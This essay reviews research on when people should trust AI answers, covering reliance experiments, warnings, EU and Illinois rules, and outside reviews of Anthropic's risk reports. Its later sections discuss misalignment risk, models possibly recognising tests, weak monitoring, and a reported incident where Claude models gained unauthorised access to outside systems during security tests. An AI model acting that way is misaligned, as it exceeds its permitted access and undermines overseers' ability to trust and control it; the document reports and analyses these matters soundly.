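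Some earlier experiments did find that a short text can help. Puppart and Aru describe two of them. In a 2021 experiment, Chiang and Yin warned people that an AI performs worse on data unlike the data it has seen before, and this reduced overreliance. In a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. People learned from Chiang and Yin's warning when to expect mistakes, which is more useful for deciding what to accept than learning that the software predicts tokens.

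One lesson can also affect people in opposite ways, which an average can hide. On average, a tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) made no significant difference to reliance. It helped people who had overestimated their own performance on earlier tasks, but those who had underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately afterwards.

### Why the mechanism reveals little about reliability

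Lessons about chatbots often start with the fact that a language model predicts the next word. More precisely, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software then selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

The model that invented six legal precedents for a court brief produced them this way. Claude also worked this way when it helped Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification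 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A fact about a system should change someone's opinion of its reliability only if the fact is more likely to be true of reliable systems than of unreliable ones, or the other way round. In terms of odds:

odds after learning the fact = odds before × (probability of the fact if the system is reliable ÷ probability of the fact if it is unreliable)

Reliable and unreliable language models both predict the next word, so learning that a model does this shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether it is reliable. Someone who thought the odds were 3 to 1 that it was reliable should still think so. If they instead learn that the model passed a test that reliable models are nine times as likely to pass as unreliable ones, they should raise the odds to 27 to 1.

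People may change their minds anyway, depending on how the lesson sounds. "It only predicts the next word" suggests guesswork, while "it has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime" suggests great knowledge. The experiments are consistent with this, though they differed from each other in many other ways. When Chen and colleagues explained the mechanism in a neutral video, people liked language models more. When Zhou and colleagues presented it as a cause of risks, people trusted the models slightly less, if their trust changed at all.

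Whether a model's next word is right depends on what the model has learned to calculate, and a general lesson can't teach that. In October 2024, Puppart and Aru could use real mistakes that ChatGPT had made on puzzles for 13- and 14-year-olds. About two years later, a language model helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A pupil who had learned in 2024 that ChatGPT predicts the next token could not have foreseen this, and would have been wrong to conclude that such a system could never do serious mathematics.

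A lesson on how AI works can still help by explaining what kinds of error are possible, as genetics lessons may have done for GM food. Someone who learns that a model can compose a reference one token at a time, like everything else it writes, can see why a reference might look perfect but not exist, and so has a good reason to look it up. One participant in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues wrote of the mechanism cards, "This explains a lot about the kinds of results I have gotten".

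However, people can know that an error is possible without knowing how often it happens. A reader who knows that some references are invented will catch the false ones by checking every reference, but ignoring them all would mean losing the real ones too. Lessons about particular weaknesses can also become outdated. Another participant objected to a card because chatbots "will tell me the source sometimes", as those that search the web can.

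Information about a model's performance addresses reliability directly, but it also needs explaining. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what an everyday user should make of a score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. They suggest that AI literacy programmes provide simple summaries of how models are likely to perform. The programmes could also correct the assumptions people make when they see a model do one task and infer that it can do another. Such assumptions work fairly well for humans. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis would be unlikely to make up a reference, so we could reasonably trust their bibliography. A language model's success at mathematics is a much weaker reason to trust its references.

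Mathematicians could accept the Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis without understanding how Claude works, because they could check it with software that treats a proof from a language model exactly like one from a person. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that such checks confirmed the result. People who know neither mathematics nor AI can rely on the result too, if they have reason to trust those who ran the checks.

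## Feedback, checking and warnings: helping users tell right answers from wrong ones

Software checked Claude's proof, but it can't check the answers to most questions people ask a chatbot. People can still sometimes find out afterwards whether an answer was right, look it up, work out their own answer first or heed a warning. They don't need to know how a language model works to do any of these.

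### Finding out whether the answer was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is by using it. In the third, 420 US students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then got advice on five of the questions from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Some students discussed each question with the model for up to five minutes, while others saw only the answer it recommended. On the first four questions, the researchers had the model always argue for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with the rest. They told about half the students the correct answer after each question.

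On the fifth question, the model produced arguments for the wrong answer in every group. For each student, the researchers used the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The table therefore shows only how often students switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Wrong answer accepted on the fifth question | Advisor right on the first four | Advisor wrong on the first four |
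|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Recommended answer only, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Recommended answer only, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students in conversations followed the advisor with a good record about three times as often as the one with a bad record, so their trust responded to reliability, as warranted trust should.

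But a good record also made the advisor's one wrong answer more convincing. Students who knew the advisor had been right four times accepted that answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had the same advisor but no feedback. Deferring to an advisor with a perfect record was reasonable, even though the researchers had planned the wrong answer, because people in these experiments were often wrong when they felt sure. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were incorrect. Feedback taught students how much to trust this advisor without teaching them to recognise a bad answer.

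The fourth experiment tested both abilities in 263 US adults, all of whom received feedback. GPT-5 advised some of them, and another participant advised the others. On the last question, the advisor always disagreed with the person's first answer and was right about half the time. People followed GPT-5 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 55% if it had been right on two. They were much less sensitive to whether its current answer was correct, accepting 78% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones (d′ of about 0.44), a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). People with human advisors accepted 65% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones (d′ of about 0.8), though the gap between the two kinds of advisor could be due to chance.

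People also trusted GPT-5 from the start. When they disagreed with it on the first question, before it had a track record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. Trust in good advisors therefore has little room to rise, so feedback is useful mainly for lowering trust in bad ones.

People sometimes notice that an advisor is unreliable and follow it anyway. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the consistently wrong advisor as mistaken more often than the consistently right one, but they adopted the final answers of both about 90% of the time. In the first experiment, students who received feedback rated the consistently wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still followed it on 61% of the final questions, which were the ones they had felt least sure about.

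The researchers told the advisor in these experiments to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. Most errors by ordinary chatbots are unintentional, and people may find those easier or harder to detect than deliberate deception. The students also had no money at stake, and five short chats in one session may be a poor guide to months of use.

No real chatbot is wrong every time, either, so users learn much less from feedback on a real one. Suppose one chatbot is right 95% of the time and another 85%, and you don't know which you have. After four right answers in a row, the probability that you have the better one rises only from 50% to 61%. To tell the two apart, users would need far more feedback than these students got, but they usually get less.

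### The cost of checking

People who get no feedback can check an answer themselves if it is worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes a choice between relying on the AI, doing the task alone, and checking the AI's answer, perhaps with the help of its explanation. Relying takes no effort but risks a mistake. On this account, overreliance is a choice that should change when checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

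This could explain why explanations hadn't reduced overreliance in earlier experiments. In many of them, checking the AI's reasoning took about as much work as doing the task. With reading-comprehension questions, for instance, users had to read the passage to check it. By contrast, it may take minutes to find a way through a large maze but only seconds to see that a suggested route runs into a wall.

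Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. Explanations did not affect overreliance on easy mazes, but on harder ones, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Easier-to-follow explanations reduced overreliance more, as did a bigger payment for getting the answer right. In the last study, people put a higher cash value on explanations when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to use.

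Later studies support the idea that making answers easier to check helps. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors. They concluded that the more reliable improvements came from features that made checking easier, such as the links to sources in the Theta experiment.

Making advice harder to use can instead make people more cautious without improving their judgement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 US adults to estimate the number of beans in a jar, then showed them advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and let them revise their estimates. Some people got advice without the last step of the calculation, so they had to do the sum themselves to find out what the model recommended. This extra work didn't help them check whether its number was any good. They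 were less likely to move towards the model's number when it would improve their estimate (67%, compared with 91% for ordinary advice) and also when it wouldn't (57%, compared with 85%). Their d′ was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for ordinary advice, so they were no better at telling the two cases apart.

In surveys, most people say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a study by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they did it at least sometimes. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, such as a web search. Others said checking would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to save time. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, which leaves them exposed to mistakes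 that look fine.

Records of real conversations suggest that checking is often harder than it should be. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 cases in which a user replied to something checkable that a chatbot had written. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The records don't show whether users clicked on a source or searched elsewhere, so this figure doesn't contradict the survey. Some of the users who questioned an answer may not have checked it successfully, since asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" means consulting the same source again.

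Of the chatbots' replies, 31.9% mentioned research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The conversations date from 2025 or earlier, and some saved records may have lost links that users saw. Still, a reply that mentions "research" without a link sounds checkable but leaves the reader to find and check the source.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

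Another method is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people wait for the AI's suggestion, let them choose whether to see it, or required them to make their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people a suggestion and an explanation straight away. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, and the designs helped most when people enjoyed effortful thinking.

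For several years this was a leading proposal for reducing overreliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people less likely to accept the AI's right suggestions. At least part of the drop in overreliance therefore came from greater caution.

The 2026 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, in which people predicted whether students would drop out, found the opposite effect on wrong answers. The odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for people who had to decide before seeing the AI's prediction as for people who saw it immediately (p = .001). Agreement with all predictions rose much less (by a factor of about 1.2, p = .06). This suggests that most of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, in which case deciding first made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

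The two studies differed in ways that may explain this. Buçinca and colleagues compared their designs against explanations, which can themselves make people more accepting of the AI's answers. Spillner and colleagues compared deciding first with seeing the prediction immediately, both with and without explanations. They suggest that people who had already put work into a case were more open to a second opinion. I think confirmation may also have contributed. People's first decisions were wrong a third of the time, and some of those mistakes must have matched the AI's. Someone who sees the AI repeat their mistake has a reason to stop thinking, while someone who sees the AI's prediction first may still check it against the student's record.

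Chance is also a serious possibility. Every participant saw the same four wrong predictions, so something peculiar to those four students could have produced the result. Nobody had money at stake or learned which decisions were right. Spillner and colleagues describe other experiments with results more favourable to deciding first. Veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less, and in another study deciding first improved people's overall performance. Neither result shows that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

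Deciding on an answer before seeing any advice is weak protection against a persuasive chatbot. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did this, but without feedback they still gave up about nine in ten of the answers they felt least sure of. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better, as in the 2021 study, but people who rated themselves as more expert in the subject did not.

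### Stated uncertainty and accuracy figures

An AI can also indicate how likely its answer is to be right. This helps only if it expresses doubt more often about wrong answers than about right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and says it is unsure about 8 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Its answers are right 44% of the time when it says it is unsure and 88% of the time when it doesn't. A user who checks only the 18 answers it flagged, rather than all 100, can catch half the errors. If the chatbot said it was unsure about everything, its warnings wouldn't help users decide what to check.

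Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people were more confident in a language model's answers than its accuracy justified. When the researchers matched the wording of the model's explanations to its internal confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, expressions of uncertainty were associated with more checking and more disputing, and the link with checking was slightly stronger. That study couldn't establish that the wording caused the checking.

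Bo and colleagues tested a cruder signal in a second task, which used questions from the US law school admission test. People answered each question, saw GPT-4o's advice and could then change their answer. Half the advice was wrong. One version used red or pink to highlight words that the model had given a low probability. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. d′ and c are calculated from the published rates using the usual formulas.

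| Version of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Highlighting mostly made people more cautious. They accepted much less wrong advice but also less right advice, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. They also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice. The highlighting may have misled them, because it can reflect uncertainty about wording even when the stated fact is correct. The researchers told participants that red meant uncertain, but not how the uncertainty was calculated.

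An accuracy figure for a whole system can help people decide how readily to accept its answers, but not which ones to reject, because a figure such as "90% accurate" applies equally to the right answers and the wrong ones. Several earlier experiments cited by Jones and colleagues found that people rely more on systems that researchers describe as more accurate, which is sensible when choosing between systems.

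Figures or descriptions for particular kinds of question are more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. The descriptions helped them detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three areas. Some respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues wanted the same information, and one asked, "What categories are more reliable?"

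### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

The simplest method is to put the same warning under every answer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw an argument for the other that they believed came from ChatGPT. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning with the argument: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

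The title overstates what the trial established. The students followed so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have made them follow less, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of the odds. The researchers also deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so the trial can't show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice while accepting right advice. A better test would use people who normally accept most of what a chatbot tells them.

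The experiments by Jones and colleagues come close to such a test. The researchers told all participants that the advisor "may not always be correct" and told them to think critically. Students without feedback still adopted a consistently wrong advisor's answer 89% of the time when they felt unsure of their own. The experiments had no group without this warning, so it may have had some effect, but it clearly didn't stop these students from often adopting wrong answers. In a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues, described by Blanchard and colleagues, warning people about AI as a source made them trust it less in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims it had made.

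The reminder to verify in the table above is an exception. People who saw it were asked to check the information and adapt it to their problem, because the model might not know their circumstances. They accepted more right advice and less wrong advice, and it was the only version that significantly improved the balance between the two. But this result comes from two test questions and about 100 people per version, and neither change was clearly significant on its own (p = .2 for right advice and .05 for wrong). In the bean-counting task, the same reminder didn't significantly improve people's judgement.

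If the effect is real, the wording may be the reason, because the reminder gives people something to do. "AI can make mistakes" only repeats what most people already know. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When respondents highlighted what they liked or disliked in sample messages, "Verify the results" got four likes for every dislike, while "AI can make mistakes" got 1.5. Kelley and colleagues recommend clear advice on checking rather than vague, repeated warnings. Some respondents wanted to know how to check.

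However, a message's popularity is a poor guide to whether it works. Respondents also liked phrases such as "constantly improving", which could make them less inclined to check answers. Google sells AI products, so it has a reason to prefer messages that customers like. The survey didn't test which wording helps people reject wrong answers.

### When the truth comes late or never

People most need help with questions they can't answer themselves, and those are also the questions on which they are least likely to find out whether the AI was right. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things. Mistakes in a will can go unnoticed until the person who made it dies. Medical outcomes can also be misleading. Most sore throats get better whatever the patient does, so someone who follows bad advice will usually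 recover and may trust the chatbot more next time.

Some parts of such advice are still quick to check. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a precedent exists, although many don't. By May 2026, a public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI fabrications. Deciding whether a real precedent supports the argument takes much longer, and a client without legal training may be unable to do it.

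Training in AI literacy doesn't fully protect users from wrong answers. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions for some of the physicians, who did significantly worse than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped at all.

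A more accurate AI doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Bean and colleagues (2026), whose study Blanchard and colleagues summarise, gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual resources. The study tested older models, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a patient who leaves out an important symptom and gets a plausible answer may never learn that anything was missing.

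Organisations can collect feedback that individuals can't. A patient who asks a chatbot for advice sees only one outcome, which may have little to do with the advice. A hospital could follow up thousands of patients and compare those who used the chatbot with similar patients who didn't. It could then tell future patients which kinds of question the chatbot handles badly. Those patients would have to trust the hospital to do the comparison properly and to publish the results even if they were embarrassing.

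## When people cannot check for themselves: disclosures, audits and literacy laws

A hospital that tracks how patients fare after using a chatbot is measuring something familiar. It is harder to imagine what evidence would show that a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems, won't deceive its developer or help someone attack a power grid. Such behaviour may be rare, may not appear in tests, and may leave traces only in the developer's internal records. People who believe a company's assurances about it are trusting either the company or someone who has checked for them.

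### What makes a checker worth trusting

A favourable assessment is informative only if an unfavourable one was possible. The assessor therefore needs the skill to find faults, independence from the company, access to the evidence, and the freedom and will to publish bad results. Outsiders also need some way to tell which assessors meet these conditions.

Suppose half of all AI systems are sound. A strict auditor passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, so a system that passes is 90% likely to be sound. A lax auditor also passes 90% of the sound ones but 60% of the unsound ones, so a system that passes is only 60% likely to be sound. Developers can advertise either result as passing an independent audit, and someone who knows nothing about the auditors has no reason to trust one system more than the other.

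How a company hires its auditor can make a large difference to how accurate the audit is. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had some auditors assigned to plants at random, paid from a central fund, and checked by repeating some of their measurements. Auditors working under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show which mattered most.

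### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, deals with explanation in several places. Article 4 originally required providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work, to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (SpringLex, *Article 4 AI literacy*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators said the old duty had burdened companies, especially small ones.

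Article 4 covers employees and others who operate AI for an organisation. It does not require training for customers or patients, although employers must consider the people on whom they will use the system. Those people could still benefit from the staff's training. A bank clerk who knows where a credit-scoring system tends to fail, for example, may catch a mistake before the bank wrongly refuses someone a loan. But the article does not specify what the training must contain, and an employer could comply with a short text like the one that made Estonian pupils reject more of ChatGPT's right answers.

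Article 13 is closer to what users need because it requires information about how well a system performs. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, such as banks, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The bank receives this information, but the loan applicant may never see it. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider also assesses its own compliance, so the accuracy figure may come from the company selling the product.

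The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 13, but they postponed the obligations on high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this postponement the most consequential change. The political agreement reached in May moved the obligations from August 2026 to December 2027, according to ToolMint's *EU Reaches Provisional Agreement on the "Digital Omnibus"* (2026). The amendments also let the European Commission limit Article 13 for AI in some products where another EU safety law already protects people at least as well.

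Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

This is a single-answer explanation, and it has the weakness that the bail experiment exposed, because the organisation defending the decision chooses its contents. It can still be useful for reasons other than trust. An applicant who learns that the bank used the wrong income can have the figure corrected. But people are unlikely to request an explanation of a mistake in their favour, and one applicant's explanation can't show that a system refuses one group more often than another. An auditor who could see all the decisions might notice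 both problems.

### Annual audits in Illinois

California and New York already require large AI developers to publish safety information, but Illinois is the first US state to also require independent audits. Its law, SB 315, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Cooley, 2026). Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year.

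Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for a safety framework, the document in which the developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. A developer could follow its framework and still be wrong about how safe its model is. A clean audit is therefore better evidence that the developer does what it promises than that its models are safe.

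The law addresses several conditions for a useful checker. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on auditors' access to evidence and on publishing the results. Independence is less certain, because developers will hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. Competence is also less certain. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that people in AI safety have about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a resident who thinks an audit was worthless can't sue.

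| Rule | Main kind of explanation | Who receives it | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 4 | Training, with the content left open | Staff | Employer |
| EU Article 13 | Performance information | Organisations using the system | Usually the provider |
| EU Article 86 | Single-answer explanation | The person affected | The organisation that made the decision |
| Illinois transparency report | Performance and accountability information | The public | The developer |
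| Illinois audit | Accountability information | The public, through published results | An auditor the developer hires |

The last column shows how much of this information comes from an organisation with an interest in how people receive it. Companies disclose less when they don't have to. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of model cards, the descriptions developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 17.4% of the cards had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations.

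### What an outside review of Anthropic found

Anthropic voluntarily lets outsiders review some of its safety claims. In August 2026 it published its *Risk Report* (2026), which is 186 pages long according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

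Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from problems it does know about. Anthropic also lists limitations. One is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report contains a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI. Claude may be a competent reviewer, but it is not independent of Anthropic.

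METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

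This difference matters even though both organisations rated the risk as low. If risk is low because models cannot do serious harm, it may not stay low with the next model. Good safeguards or well-understood training would give some reason to expect later models to be safe too. Someone who trusted Anthropic's models because they believed its alignment methods had been shown to work would have had about the right level of trust, but partly by luck.

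Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would probably have missed it, readers learn very little from the company's verdict of "low". A very careful reader might have suspected this from the listed limitations, but would have struggled to judge how serious they were.

No reader of the public report could have discovered the third problem. METR's reviewers saw an internal version with examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at length about the public version (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*) and found it reassuring only if he assumed that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. A course on how language models work wouldn't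 help anyone test that assumption. METR could test part of it, but only against what Anthropic had written down for internal use.

In its other reviews, METR has also agreed with the company's verdict but criticised the case for it. In May, METR (2026) accepted that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. But its reviewers would probably have disagreed if they had seen only the evidence in the company's February report. They relied partly on METR's own tests, and they noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

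### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence somewhat, because outsiders would never see a review that a company had blocked. METR (2026) disclosed that, in September, Anthropic could also edit the summary of a METR test of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. That test drew heavily on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR did the work unpaid, so it had no fee to lose.

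The terms have since improved. According to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that the company would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. METR was free to state its main conclusions in the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers.

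METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is better than not knowing that anything is missing, but they can't weigh that evidence themselves. The more a company redacts, the more the public has to rely on METR's judgement. However, a full account of how Anthropic speeds up its research might well help its competitors do the same.

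Preparing material for an outside reviewer can uncover problems before the reviewer reads it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed some relevant ones. Staff found these in August while collecting material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident. A much larger search then found no other cases as serious.

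Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators working inside AI companies with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can play this role, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

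The objection about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access after an embarrassing review, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The objection about friendships is reasonable too, although METR's published criticisms are some evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it. People without technical knowledge can look for such criticisms. If a checker has never published anything unwelcome to the companies it checks, its approval gives little reason to trust them. But a record of criticism doesn't prove independence, because a friendly checker could publish minor complaints to look strict.

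Having the same evaluator examine several companies would also help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. People who can't judge one company's risk assessment may still be able to tell which company the evaluator criticised most, if it had similar access to all of them.

### Labels and certificates

Few people will read a METR review, but many would notice a label calling a product "certified trustworthy AI". In studies that Zhou and colleagues summarise, such labels made people trust AI more and more willing to use it. Certificates also raised people's trust in a system before they had used it, and made them less vigilant. The strength of these effects depended partly on people's knowledge of AI and their experience of using the system.

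More trust is a good result if the certifier is strict, but lower vigilance is a problem even then. A system that deserves its certificate still makes mistakes, and sometimes only users can catch them. A certificate, like an overall accuracy figure, can't help users identify the wrong answers.

Lax certifiers may even attract the worst applicants. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe, once the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices. He found that the sites it certified were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites, so shoppers should have treated the seal as a warning. Dishonest shops had more to gain from a seal than honest shops with regular customers, and TRUSTe did not check applicants thoroughly. A stricter rival's certificates were a somewhat useful sign of safety, so the problem was how TRUSTe awarded its seals.

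Researchers could test whether people notice such differences by showing them AI systems with certificates from two invented bodies, along with how many applicants each body had rejected and how many of its certified systems had later failed. If the stricter body's certificate raised trust more, people would be using this record, but if both raised trust equally, people would be responding to the word "certified" instead. A certificate should also name the purpose it covers, since O'Neill's reply about fishmongers, "To do what?", also applies to a certified chatbot.

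### Trust in AI companies

Many people already doubt what AI companies tell them. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, October 2026) reports that most American voters don't trust the companies' leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, October 2026) reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the biggest AI companies. An earlier Euronews article, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), describes surveys in Europe and the US in which people trusted the makers of AI even less than AI itself.

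Some of this distrust is reasonable. A company that wants to sell a model has a motive to call it safe, just as the nuclear industry did in Nevada. But people who distrust all AI companies equally don't distinguish a company that lets outsiders publish criticism from one that lets nobody in, which gives companies less reason to accept scrutiny. Polls about "AI companies" as a group can't show whether people make this distinction. Pollsters could describe the same safety claim to three groups, telling the first that an outside evaluator had confirmed it, the second that the evaluator had found the evidence inadequate, and the third nothing about an evaluation. Warranted trust would be higher in the first group than in the third, and lower in the second.

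Low trust in companies could also spread to their auditors. Someone who hears that METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices may conclude that METR is part of Anthropic. Such access helps auditors learn more, but it can also make them look less independent, and perhaps make them less so.

### The civic case for teaching how AI works

Most people will never audit a model, and experiments give mixed evidence that lessons about AI help people judge its answers. Another good argument for such lessons is that people have a say in how their society uses AI and should be able to understand what they are deciding. The AI Act's preamble lists "democratic control" as one purpose of AI literacy.

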